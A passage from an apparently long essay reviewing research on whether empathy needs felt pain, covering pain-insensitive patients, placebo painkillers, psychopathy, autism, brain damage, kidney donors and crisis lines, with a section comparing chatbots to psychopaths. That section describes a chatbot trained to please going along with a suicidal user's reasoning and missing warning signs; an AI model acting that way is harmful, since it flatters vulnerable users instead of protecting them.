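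Riečanský and Lamm report that when experimenters apply a normally painful stimulus to such patients, the usual pain regions respond as they do in anyone else, although the patients feel no pain. A defender of the shared representations account could reply that the patients may therefore have the shared machinery and use it to understand others. But this would not support premise 1, that empathy arises from bodily feeling. If the machinery can produce empathy in someone who has never felt the pain, empathy does not require the feeling. The finding is also a reason for caution about every scan in this field, since activity in these regions does not prove that the person in the scanner feels pain, whether their own or somebody else's.

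A brain that grows up without pain may also develop differently. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, suggest that the patients reach the same result more deliberately than most people, by reasoning about the other person's perspective. If so, we can learn little from the patients about how empathy usually works. Their reasoning would still be an example of a substitute for pain, which makes them more relevant to premise 3 than people with ordinary brains.

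### What these patients still feel

The patients don't feel physical pain, but they do feel fear, grief, embarrassment and many other bodily feelings. Danziger suggested to Science News that they may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. Jarrett mentions evidence that fits this idea: the insula and midcingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion. The idea would explain why the more emotionally empathetic patients did better, but nobody measured whether the patients were relating the two kinds of pain.

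Gerrans gives a reason to take the suggestion seriously, which is that the sensation and the distress of pain can occur separately. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of damage to the back part of the insula, say they are in pain, often intense, but it doesn't bother them and they make no effort to avoid it. Some patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain reported that the pain was as strong as before but no longer troubled them. People with congenital insensitivity lack the sensation that locates and identifies damage, but their circuitry for distress, the part of pain that makes suffering bad, is intact. According to Gerrans, they become distressed when they look at images of injuries.

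The experiments refute the claim that you must have felt physical pain to recognise and respond to it in others, but they do not test whether you must have felt something bad. As far as anyone knows, a text-trained system has felt neither physical pain nor anything else bad. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who commented on the study for Science News, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. In both cases the observer uses what he has felt to understand something he hasn't. These examples don't show whether something with no feelings at all could do the same, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that on people.

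The woman who smelled her flesh burning surely knew that fire is dangerous, but she got burned because nothing alerted her in time. A smoke detector or a watchful friend could have helped her notice. Her injury doesn't show that knowledge is a poor substitute for pain once someone has noticed the danger, and it doesn't suggest that she would have left somebody else's hand on the stove.

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found no sign that more pain makes people more empathic. They compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy people. The injured group scored lower on a standard empathy questionnaire (55 against 68) and were slower to classify a picture of a needle in a hand as painful. The more unpleasant they rated their long-term pain, the less empathic concern they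 reported, with a correlation of −0.62. With so few people, we can't separate the effect of pain from that of the injury and everything that follows it, and an earlier study found that spinal patients were better than others at taking another's perspective. Being in pain now is also different from having been in pain in the past.

### Dulling pain in people who normally feel it

Patients who have never felt pain show whether someone can acquire empathy for pain without experiencing it. Painkillers allow a different test, because a person who takes one still remembers years of pain and the drug changes only the present state of their pain system. If their response to other people's pain also weakens, they must be using that system when they respond.

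In 2015, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues at the University of Vienna did the best-known experiments, using pills that contained no drug. In this kind of experiment, a medical student posing as the study doctor presents the pill as a powerful painkiller. The experimenters then secretly turn down the electric shocks so that the participant believes the pill is working. These participants rated their own shocks as less painful. They also rated another person's shocks as less painful and less unpleasant to watch than people who took no pill did, and their midcingulate cortex and left anterior insula were less active while they watched. Placebo pain relief works partly through the body's own opioids, so the team gave some participants naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone removed the effect on both participants' own pain and their empathy.

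That pattern is good evidence for some common mechanism. However, people who believe they have taken a painkiller also have expectations about what they should feel, and these could affect both ratings. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, raised this problem with their laboratory's earlier work and tried to avoid it. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and told them that both were contrast agents for the scanner. They predicted that blocking the body's opioids would make people more sensitive to their own pain and to other people's.

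Participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch the other person being shocked, the opposite of what was predicted. Their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly, and neither did the time they could keep a hand in cold water. A technical fault ruined the brain scans. Braunstein and colleagues argue that the result still supports a shared mechanism, because the two kinds of pain moved in the same direction. It offers some support, but less than the predicted increase would have, and the effects were small (0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations, in a study that could reliably detect only effects of 0.43 or more). They also argue that the drug cannot simply have dulled all experience, since estimates of the other person's pain did not change significantly. But a drug that made everything a little less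 unpleasant might also leave those estimates unchanged, because people can judge that a shock hurts somebody without being upset by it.

Researchers have also tried dulling pain in only one part of the body. If we understand an injured right hand by using the brain's map of our own right hand, then numbing that hand should reduce empathy for right hands in particular. Hartmann and colleagues put a fake anaesthetic gel on the right hands of 45 people and showed them pictures of left and right hands in everyday accidents. Neither the ratings nor the scans showed a reduction specific to right hands. The anterior insula was more active when participants saw right hands in pain, the opposite of the prediction. An analysis the team had not planned in advance suggested that the gel affected empathy generally, but the study had no group without the gel for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues conclude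 that people share the unpleasantness of pain more than its location.

Hypnosis had a clearer effect on brain activity. Braboszcz and colleagues scanned 20 healthy people, three of whom they later excluded, both in their normal state and after an anaesthetist had used hypnosis to numb the right hand. The order of the two conditions varied between participants. Under hypnosis, participants could take heat about 1.3 degrees higher before they called it painful. In their normal state, photographs of hands in painful surgical situations activated the insula, amygdala and other pain-related regions, but under hypnosis this response was no longer significant. Unusual pictures of other body parts still produced strong responses, so the participants were not just drowsy. But the team could not collect subjective ratings of pain in the scanner, and the patients who feel no pain show why we shouldn't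 infer empathy from a scan alone. We therefore don't know whether the hypnotised participants cared any less about the hands in the photographs.

An ordinary painkiller seems to have a similar effect. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind experiment in which students took either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, got to know one another, and then heard blasts of loud noise. Those on the drug found the noise less unpleasant and thought it would be less unpleasant for others. They also reported less personal distress and less empathic concern for people hearing the same blasts. The drop in concern is the most worrying result, because Bloom and Prinz wanted to keep concern when they argued against shared feeling.

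It is unclear how far other laboratories have confirmed these findings. Hartmann and colleagues say that an independent group using real painkillers has replicated the Vienna ratings. Five years later, Braunstein and colleagues say the placebo studies still await independent replication, and they cite the acetaminophen work only as a similar finding. The more cautious description seems right, because an experiment with a different drug and a different kind of unpleasantness is related to the original but does not repeat it. The acetaminophen researchers have since reported, in *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), that the drug also reduces people's sharing of others' positive feelings. That result fits a drug that blunts emotion in general at least as well as one that acts on a system for understanding pain.

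### Does less pain mean less help?

We can learn little from ratings and scans about what people do. In *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues (2018) let participants pay to reduce someone else's pain. In each round, the participant watched a video of a woman receiving a painful stimulus, then got six euros and could give up some of the money to make her next stimulus milder. The woman was working with the experimenters, and the videos were prerecorded. In some videos, a belt hit her hand and only the hand's reaction was visible. In others, she got an electric shock and her face showed the pain.

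Gallo and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb the part of each participant's somatosensory cortex that represents the hand. Participants gave about as much money on average as they did under a sham treatment, but they matched their gifts to the pain less closely when they could see only the hand. The slope linking donations to pain fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on a standardised scale. When they could see the face, the slope stayed the same. In a separate experiment, a weak electric current meant to boost the same area made people's ratings of pain in the hand videos slightly more accurate. The researchers infer that the area helps turn the sight of a moving hand into an estimate of how much it hurts, and that the decision to help happens elsewhere.

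The magnetic stimulation analysis used data from only 15 people, and its key result was barely significant (p = 0.04), so it needs repeating. But the result agrees well with Danziger's work. In both, an impaired pain or touch system made observers worse at judging injuries to a body, but made little or no difference when a face expressed the pain. An observer's own body seems to help them judge severity when the victim isn't communicating it, but neither result suggests that the body also supplies the wish to help.

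A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. The researchers gave a similar task to 13 people who say they feel on their own bodies the pain they see in others, and to 18 who do not. The first group gave away an average of 3.32 of every six credits, compared with 1.94 in the second, and increased their gifts more steeply as the pain got worse. The first group scored no higher on an empathy questionnaire, so greater general sympathy does not obviously explain the difference.

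The sensation may not have caused the giving. The researchers grouped people by their answer to one yes-or-no question at the end of the experiment, and people who had just given away a lot of money to spare a stranger pain may have been more likely to say they feel other people's pain. Seven participants also came from an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which people with such sensations had been unusually generous. When Ioumpa and colleagues grouped people by a detailed questionnaire instead, the difference was smaller and the evidence for it was inconclusive.

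The most direct test is to reduce people's own pain and then count how often they help. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave a placebo painkiller to 45 people and nothing to another 45. Each participant then made 75 choices on behalf of a stranger who was supposedly about to get six painful shocks. The participant could rest and let all six happen, or squeeze a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their full strength to cancel one to five of them.

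The placebo group chose to help significantly less often only when the effort would cancel a single shock. When it would cancel five, the two groups behaved almost identically. When they did help, the placebo group also squeezed slightly less hard (0.43 versus 0.44 on the study's measure of force). They squeezed just as hard as the other group to win money for themselves, so the pill had not made them weaker or less willing to exert effort in general.

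It is not clear that reduced empathy was the reason. The pill dulled participants' own pain but did not significantly change how much pain they attributed to the other person or how unpleasant they found it to watch, so the study did not reproduce the laboratory's earlier result. In an unplanned analysis of individual differences, people whose own pain had fallen further were less bothered by the stranger's shocks, and people who were less bothered helped less. The shared representations account would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if some people simply give low ratings to everything unpleasant.

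The difference disappeared when help would do the most good, which is the important finding for the argument about high stakes. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a serious need creates a strong moral urge to help, so the painkiller has little effect, whereas people decide according to how they feel when the benefit is trivial. They have not tested this explanation, and five electric shocks are much less serious than a threat to someone's life. If they are right, sharing another person's pain matters most for small kindnesses, and people in an emergency act on the moral urge instead.

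## Evidence from psychopathy, autism, brain damage and extreme altruism

A placebo painkiller slightly weakens a person's response to other people's pain for about an hour, whereas people with psychopathy have a weak response all their lives. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes psychopathy as a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. People who score high on psychopathy commit more crimes than others. Defenders of premise 2 can attribute these crimes to a lack of shared feeling, but other traits on the list could also explain them.

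### Psychopathy: what people know and what they do

People who don't share others' feelings may never learn what is wrong. A common test of this is whether they distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a classmate, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to draw this distinction and treated both kinds of act as seriously wrong. But they may have been trying to impress the experimenter.

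Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to rule this out by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each category. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the instruction made the test easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, so clever prisoners may have worked out the answers from how other people talk. Prisoners who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Levy's criticism weakens the claim that psychopathic offenders have a normal moral sense. But if someone can learn the distinction from other people's language, they have the kind of substitute that premise 3 rules out.

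Marshall and colleagues combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true correlation may be lower than 0.14. Much of the analysis relies on dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and the researchers counted willingness to kill as the deviant answer, though some moral philosophers would give that answer after careful thought.

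Psychopathic traits may be more strongly linked to action than to judgement. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether an act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. However, the choices were imaginary, and few of the students can have been clinical psychopaths. A more recent review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes an online study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their personal standards and their understanding of what society considers wrong.

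Overall, psychopathic people's knowledge of right and wrong seems much closer to normal than their conduct. Marshall and colleagues quote a 1962 description of people who "know the words, but not the music". This gap between knowledge and conduct supports Hume's view that understanding alone does not move anyone to act. A psychopathic man who received the message about the sister and the dog might understand exactly what it meant and still do nothing.

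### Sharing feelings on request

He might also be able to feel something for the writer if he tried. Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands and 26 other people while they watched short films of two hands. One hand touched the other lovingly, hurt it, pushed it away or did nothing emotionally significant. The participants first watched the films as they would any others, then watched again with instructions to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, the experimenters touched and hurt the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions each person used for such experiences.

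During ordinary viewing, these regions were less active in the offenders than in the comparison group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. According to the team's press release, reproduced in TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, psychopathy may be a reduced tendency to empathise rather than an inability. The release adds that nobody knows whether offenders switch their empathy on and off like this in ordinary life.

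Other brain-scan studies have produced different results. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), offenders with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula even when they were deliberately imagining another person in pain. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that psychopathic offenders responded more strongly than other people to violent film scenes, including in the insula, but this could reflect excitement as easily as sympathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* also warns that Meffert's evidence is purely neural. We do not know whether the offenders in that study felt anything when they tried to empathize, or whether they would have helped.

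If Meffert's team is right, the weakness matters most at the step of noticing, because nobody tells the reader of the message about the dog to empathise, as an experimenter tells an offender to.

### Do empathy scores predict violence?

If shared feeling is what keeps people from hurting one another, people with less of it should be more violent. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), by David Vachon and colleagues, tested this by pooling 106 results from studies of adults. The overall correlation was −0.11, so empathy scores account for about 1% of the differences in aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

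Difficulty controlling emotions is more closely related to aggression. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.25, and 0.33 for harmful ways of handling emotion. Offenders show a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) than in affective empathy (sharing those feelings). *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) compared offenders with non-offenders across 38 studies and found a gap of 0.43 standard deviations in cognitive empathy and 0.19 in affective empathy. A much larger analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, found the same pattern in antisocial groups (0.43 against 0.11). But people high in psychopathy had a larger deficit in affective empathy (0.40) than in cognitive empathy (0.22).

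These figures count against a simple version of premise 2, but there are two reasons not to rely on them too heavily. First, most of the studies in Vachon's analysis used a few questionnaires on which people described their own empathy, and people may misjudge it or lie about it. Second, the questionnaires covered only the range from indifference to warmth, so they couldn't identify people who enjoy another's pain. Vachon and a colleague later wrote a questionnaire that covers this enjoyment, and its scores were more strongly related to aggression, which suggests that cruelty predicts violence better than indifference does.

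Refraining from violence is also a low standard, since a bystander who watches a child drown meets it. Empathy scores predict helping better than they predict violence. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying* combined 20 studies and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.33 between empathy scores and standing up for a bullied classmate. Volk, Brazil and Dane surveyed adolescents and found that caring about others' feelings predicted helping better than sharing or understanding those feelings did. This survey also relied entirely on self-reports, but it separated concern from other kinds of empathy, a distinction that Prinz accused researchers of neglecting.

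### Autism and moral concern

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses autism to argue against the idea that psychopaths behave badly because they lack empathy. Autistic people often have trouble working out what others think and feel, and much of the psychology of the time described this as a lack of empathy. Yet many of them care a great deal about doing right and are distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett reasons that if both groups have an empathy deficit but only psychopaths are amoral, the deficit cannot be the cause. She concludes that moral agents need something closer to Kant's sense of duty than to Hume's sympathy.

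Kennett's argument has a gap, because "empathy" means different things for the two groups. Autistic people commonly have difficulty mainly with cognitive empathy, while people with psychopathy are markedly weak in affective empathy. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tested the two separately with photographs of people in emotional situations. Autistic adults were less accurate at saying what the people felt, but reported as much emotional response and concern as other adults did. A defender of Hume can therefore say that autistic people are moral because their concern for others is intact. Kennett's example still shows that people who are poor at mind-reading can have strong moral commitments, but it doesn't show that duty can motivate moral behavior without any feeling.

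Later studies have made it less certain even what the difficulty is. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful shocks. How strongly the insula responded depended on alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own feelings), not on autism itself. Alexithymia is common among autistic people but far from universal, so studies that don't account for it may attribute its effects to autism. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brain responses to others' experiences can be fairly normal when they are told to empathise, as the Dutch offenders' responses were.

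The two groups also differ in degree. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish experiment with 20 autistic men, 19 psychopathic offenders and 19 other men. Brain activity linked to mirroring others' expressions was reduced in the offenders for almost every expression except crying, but in the autistic men only for laughter and disgust.

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton disputes that the difficulty lies only with autistic people. He calls it a "double empathy problem", since non-autistic people often misread autistic people too. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) sets out the argument that autistic people are deficient moral agents because they have an empathy deficit, then questions why writers assume that everybody else's moral agency is intact. In practice, a listener may miss danger because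 the speaker shows distress in an unfamiliar way. An autistic friend who asks, "Do you mean you are going to die?" may respond better to the example message than a more socially fluent friend who trusts its cheerful tone.

### Frontal damage and the somatic marker hypothesis

A brain injury can take away some of a person's ordinary feelings, which allows a before-and-after comparison that isn't possible with psychopathy or autism. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had an operation for a tumour that damaged the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Elliot's intelligence remained well above average, and in tests he could list sensible ways to handle a social problem and predict what each would lead to. But he could not manage his working day, and he lost his job, savings and marriage. He told Damasio that pictures of people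 injured or about to drown, which would once have upset him, no longer did.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which runs in four steps:

1. An event, such as losing money to a dishonest partner, produces a reaction in the body: a racing heart, sweating, a sinking stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Elliot, stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
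3. When the person later considers a similar choice, this area brings the state back. It may do so in the body itself or only in the brain regions that represent the body, a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.
4. The revived state marks the option as bad or good, often before the person has reasoned about it, and so narrows the choice.

Someone with damage to this area can still reason about the options, but none of them feels worse than another.

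Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players turn over 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card in play money but carry occasional heavy losses, so ten cards lose $250 on average. The other two pay $50 a card but carry smaller losses, so ten cards gain $250 on average. Healthy players gradually move to the safer decks, whereas patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the risky ones. In an experiment published in 1997, with ten healthy players and six patients, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients never sweated in anticipation, and three of them kept choosing badly even after correctly explaining which decks were bad.

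Critics have questioned most of this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so the sweating need not have guided them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks look good at first because their heavy losses come late. When they moved the losses earlier, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy players. The patients may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, which can be explained without a theory about the body. And people whose spinal injuries cut off most of the feedback from their bodies perform normally on the task. Damasio can reply that signals still reach their brains through the bloodstream and the vagus nerve, or that they use the as-if loop. The second reply saves the hypothesis only by making the body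 unnecessary at the moment of decision.

The task also measures how well people look after their own winnings. The evidence on how brain damage affects responses to others comes mainly from questionnaires. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* found that injured people rated themselves below healthy people on cognitive empathy (by 0.68 standard deviations), affective empathy (0.43) and empathic concern (0.38), but not on personal distress. *Walking a fine line* cites research in which patients with ventromedial damage had lower cognitive but not affective empathy, while patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, further out to the side, had lower affective but not cognitive empathy. So Elliot's injury may have harmed his ability to understand others more than his ability to share their feelings. The same review mentions that people whose automatic bodily reactions (such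 as changes in heart rate) have failed report less emotional empathy than healthy people of their age and sex. This finding gives premise 1 some support, although it concerns how strongly people say they feel and not whether they help.

The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter more. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both stole and lied, and neither showed much guilt. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that someone who has already learned what matters can keep that knowledge after losing the feeling, while a child without normal emotional responses may never learn it. Feeling would then be necessary in the second sense, as a condition of learning.

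### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people volunteer to give a kidney to a stranger. The operation is painful and carries a small risk of death, and the donor gets nothing in return. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, and colleagues (2014) compared 19 such donors with 20 similar people who had not donated. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more strongly to photographs of frightened faces. Those with stronger responses were better at recognising fear. Psychopathic people tend to show the opposite on all three measures, and Marsh suggests the two groups lie at opposite ends of one scale of caring.

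In a later study from her laboratory, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) applied painful pressure to 25 donors and 27 comparison participants, and had them watch a stranger receive it. In donors, the anterior insula responded more similarly to their own pain and the stranger's than it did in comparison participants. The same was true when they or the stranger were waiting in fear for the pain. This is the field's best evidence for premise 2, because it connects shared responses to a real sacrifice rather than to a few euros or squeezes of a handgrip. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues add that the result shows the limits of self-report, which is another reason for caution about Vachon's small correlation.

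However, the researchers scanned people who had already donated, and donating might itself change how someone responds to suffering. Donors also usually decide without seeing the recipient's face or hearing them in pain. They hear that strangers die waiting for kidneys, then spend weeks or months on medical tests during which they could withdraw, so a sudden reaction to a frightened face cannot be their only motivation. In 2023 Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues compared several groups of exceptional helpers, including kidney donors and heroic rescuers, with other people. The helpers stood out for valuing strangers' welfare almost as much as that of people close to them, and for feeling less personal distress. They seem to respond strongly to suffering while being able to stay calm in front of it.

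A study of this kind cannot show that shared feeling is necessary either. It shows that people who do something as rare and generous as donating a kidney tend to respond strongly to others' pain, but most good responses in an emergency, such as calling an ambulance, require much less sacrifice.

### Are chatbots like psychopaths?

People who worry about chatbots sometimes compare them to psychopaths. They argue that both can recognise what someone feels and say the right thing, but neither shares the feeling, so neither will hold back from doing harm. Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues made a version of this argument in *Science Robotics* in 2023, warning that building machines with only the cognitive side of empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour.

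The comparison assumes that missing empathy is what makes psychopaths dangerous. But they also want money, sex and status, and they are bad at resisting what they want. Marshall and colleagues give a lack of concern for morality, poor impulse control and deficient empathy as possible reasons for psychopathic people's behaviour, and nobody has cleanly separated the three. A con man who notices that a widow is lonely exploits her loneliness because he wants her savings. If he didn't want them, his coldness would be much less of a danger to her.

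A language model does not get hungry or greedy as a psychopathic con man does, and learning to predict text doesn't obviously give it a motive to enrich itself. But it can still be unsafe, because a system trained to please may go along with a suicidal user's reasoning. The resulting harm could be as bad as a psychopath's, though the cause and remedy would be different. Developers can change what they reward in training, while nobody has found a way to retrain a con man's appetites.

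Elliot may be a closer comparison. He wished nobody harm and gave good answers when psychologists asked him what someone ought to do, but he did not use that knowledge in daily life. A chatbot could likewise list the warning signs of suicide correctly in a quiz but miss them in the fortieth message of a friendly conversation about a dog. A test of its knowledge would not detect that failure, just as intelligence tests did not detect Elliot's.

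Psychopathic people can be charming in the clinic, so we can infer little from fluent sympathy about what the speaker will do next. But the comparison with psychopaths gives no reason to think that a system without shared feeling must exploit people. The kidney donors and the adolescents in Volk's survey suggest that the weight a helper gives to the other person's welfare matters most. In people that weight seems to come with feeling, while a chatbot would have to get it from training.

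## Empathy among doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors

Doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors regularly respond to people in danger, and researchers can check how those people fare afterwards. If premise 2 is right, the more empathetic professionals should get better results.

Researchers measure clinicians' empathy by asking clinicians about themselves, asking patients about their clinicians, or having observers rate a conversation. Patients and observers can judge only the empathy a clinician expresses. Clinicians could report what they feel, but the questionnaire doctors most often fill in is mainly about understanding.

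### Doctors' empathy and diabetes

Diabetes suits this kind of research because a blood test shows how a patient is doing, whatever the patient thinks of the doctor. In 2011 Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues reported on 891 patients of 29 family doctors in Philadelphia who had completed the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire that Hojat's team designed for doctors. Of the patients whose doctors scored high, 56% had good control of their blood sugar, compared with 40% of those whose doctors scored low. Cholesterol followed the same pattern, according to *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a later study of the questionnaire.

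Stefano Del Canale and colleagues (2012) studied a higher-stakes outcome, hospital admission for dangerous complications such as diabetic coma, among 20,961 people with diabetes in Parma, Italy. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 among patients of doctors with high empathy scores, 7.1 for moderate scores and 6.5 for low scores. The rate was higher for moderate scores than for low scores, which isn't what we would expect if empathy prevents these complications. But the complications are rare, so each rate depends on only a few dozen patients.

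Neither study assigned patients to doctors at random. A conscientious doctor might give caring answers on a questionnaire and also follow up on missed blood tests, and the follow-up, rather than the empathy, could be keeping patients out of hospital.

Even if empathy deserves the credit, it may not be the kind that premise 1 is about. *Validation of the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy in Spanish medical students* quotes Hojat's definition of clinical empathy as "a predominantly cognitive" attribute that consists of understanding the patient's experience and being able to communicate that understanding. It is also unclear how the doctors' empathy affected their patients. According to *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance*, patients of the same 29 doctors gave average empathy ratings of 30.1 to the high scorers, 30.0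 to the moderate scorers and 28.8 to the low scorers. These differences were not statistically significant. With so few doctors, a real difference could have gone undetected, but the patients evidently did not see a large one.

Randomised trials are better evidence of cause. Jeremy Howick and colleagues (2018) pooled trials in which some clinicians had been trained or told to show more empathy. Those clinicians' patients did better on outcomes such as pain and anxiety by about 0.18 standard deviations, so showing empathy seems to help a little. The trials did not establish whether the clinicians felt more empathy, and they did not involve emergencies.

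### Therapists and the correlation of 0.28

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and how well their clients did. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, so differences in empathy account for about 8% of the differences in outcome.

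Elliott and colleagues call empathy a moderately strong predictor of how well clients do. If therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes both follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients whose therapists are above average in empathy will do better than the typical client, compared with 41% of other clients. Other factors still mostly decide whether a client recovers.

The correlation doesn't show that empathy causes recovery. Clients who are already getting better may think more highly of their therapist. Clients who are easier to empathise with may also be the ones who would have recovered anyway. Goldberg's team found some evidence for this when they used software to rate what therapists said in sessions. The same therapist tended to show less empathy to clients whose symptoms were worse at the start. Empathy ratings were not significantly associated with improvement in symptoms, but therapists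 who asked more open questions and reflected more of what clients said tended to have clients who improved more.

Elliott and colleagues also found that perceived empathy predicted outcome better than empathic accuracy did. Accuracy tests compare what the therapist thinks the client is feeling with the client's own report. It seems to matter more that clients feel understood than that the therapist has understood them correctly. However, the comparison may overstate how well perceived empathy predicts outcome, because a happy client might give the therapist high marks for everything, whereas accuracy scores are harder to inflate.

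Sounding understanding is not enough either. Therapists often use empathic reflections, restating what the client seems to be saying or feeling. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, found almost no relation between using them and good results, and concludes that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. This need not conflict with the result from Goldberg's team, which came from comparing therapists with one another, because a therapist who reflects often may be better in other ways too. The team found no such association when they compared clients of the same therapist.

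### What helps callers to a crisis line

In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues had observers listen silently to 2,611 calls to 14 helplines in the United States and rate the helper's behaviour and any change in the caller. In the team's 2007 analysis of 1,431 crisis calls, outcomes were better when helpers showed empathy and respect, made good contact with the caller, and worked with them on a solution. Active listening, which relies on reflecting back what the caller says, was not significantly associated with good outcomes.

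*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports serious failures on some crisis line calls. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. On 15.6% of calls, they fell below the minimum acceptable standard, for instance by lacking empathy or respect. On four calls, the helper urged the caller to go through with suicide. Twice, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue themselves because the helper had not. All of these helpers had bodies and had presumably felt pain, and most had chosen this work.

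Fixed procedures seem to have made helpers more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts. Joiner (2007) sets out the standards for assessing suicide risk that the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988, introduced for the centres in its network. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014. Helpers at centres in the network asked about current suicidal thoughts on 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. The centres may have differed in other ways, but a rule to ask every caller is the obvious explanation.

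Training helps too. In a randomised trial, Madelyn Gould and colleagues staggered the introduction of a two-day suicide intervention course across Lifeline centres, and observers monitored 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. Trained counsellors were also more likely to explore the caller's reasons for living. But their risk assessments were no more thorough, so the course seems to have improved the conversation more than the judgement of danger. We don't know whether it changed what the counsellors felt.

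Mishara, Daigle and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help*, went back to the 1,431 American calls and found that centres staffed by lay volunteers showed more empathy and respect, and assessed risk more often, than centres with paid professionals. Good training could produce both results, so the volunteers did not necessarily ask about risk because they cared more.

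Callers view the calls much more favourably than observers do. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. About 41% had suicidal thoughts again after the call.

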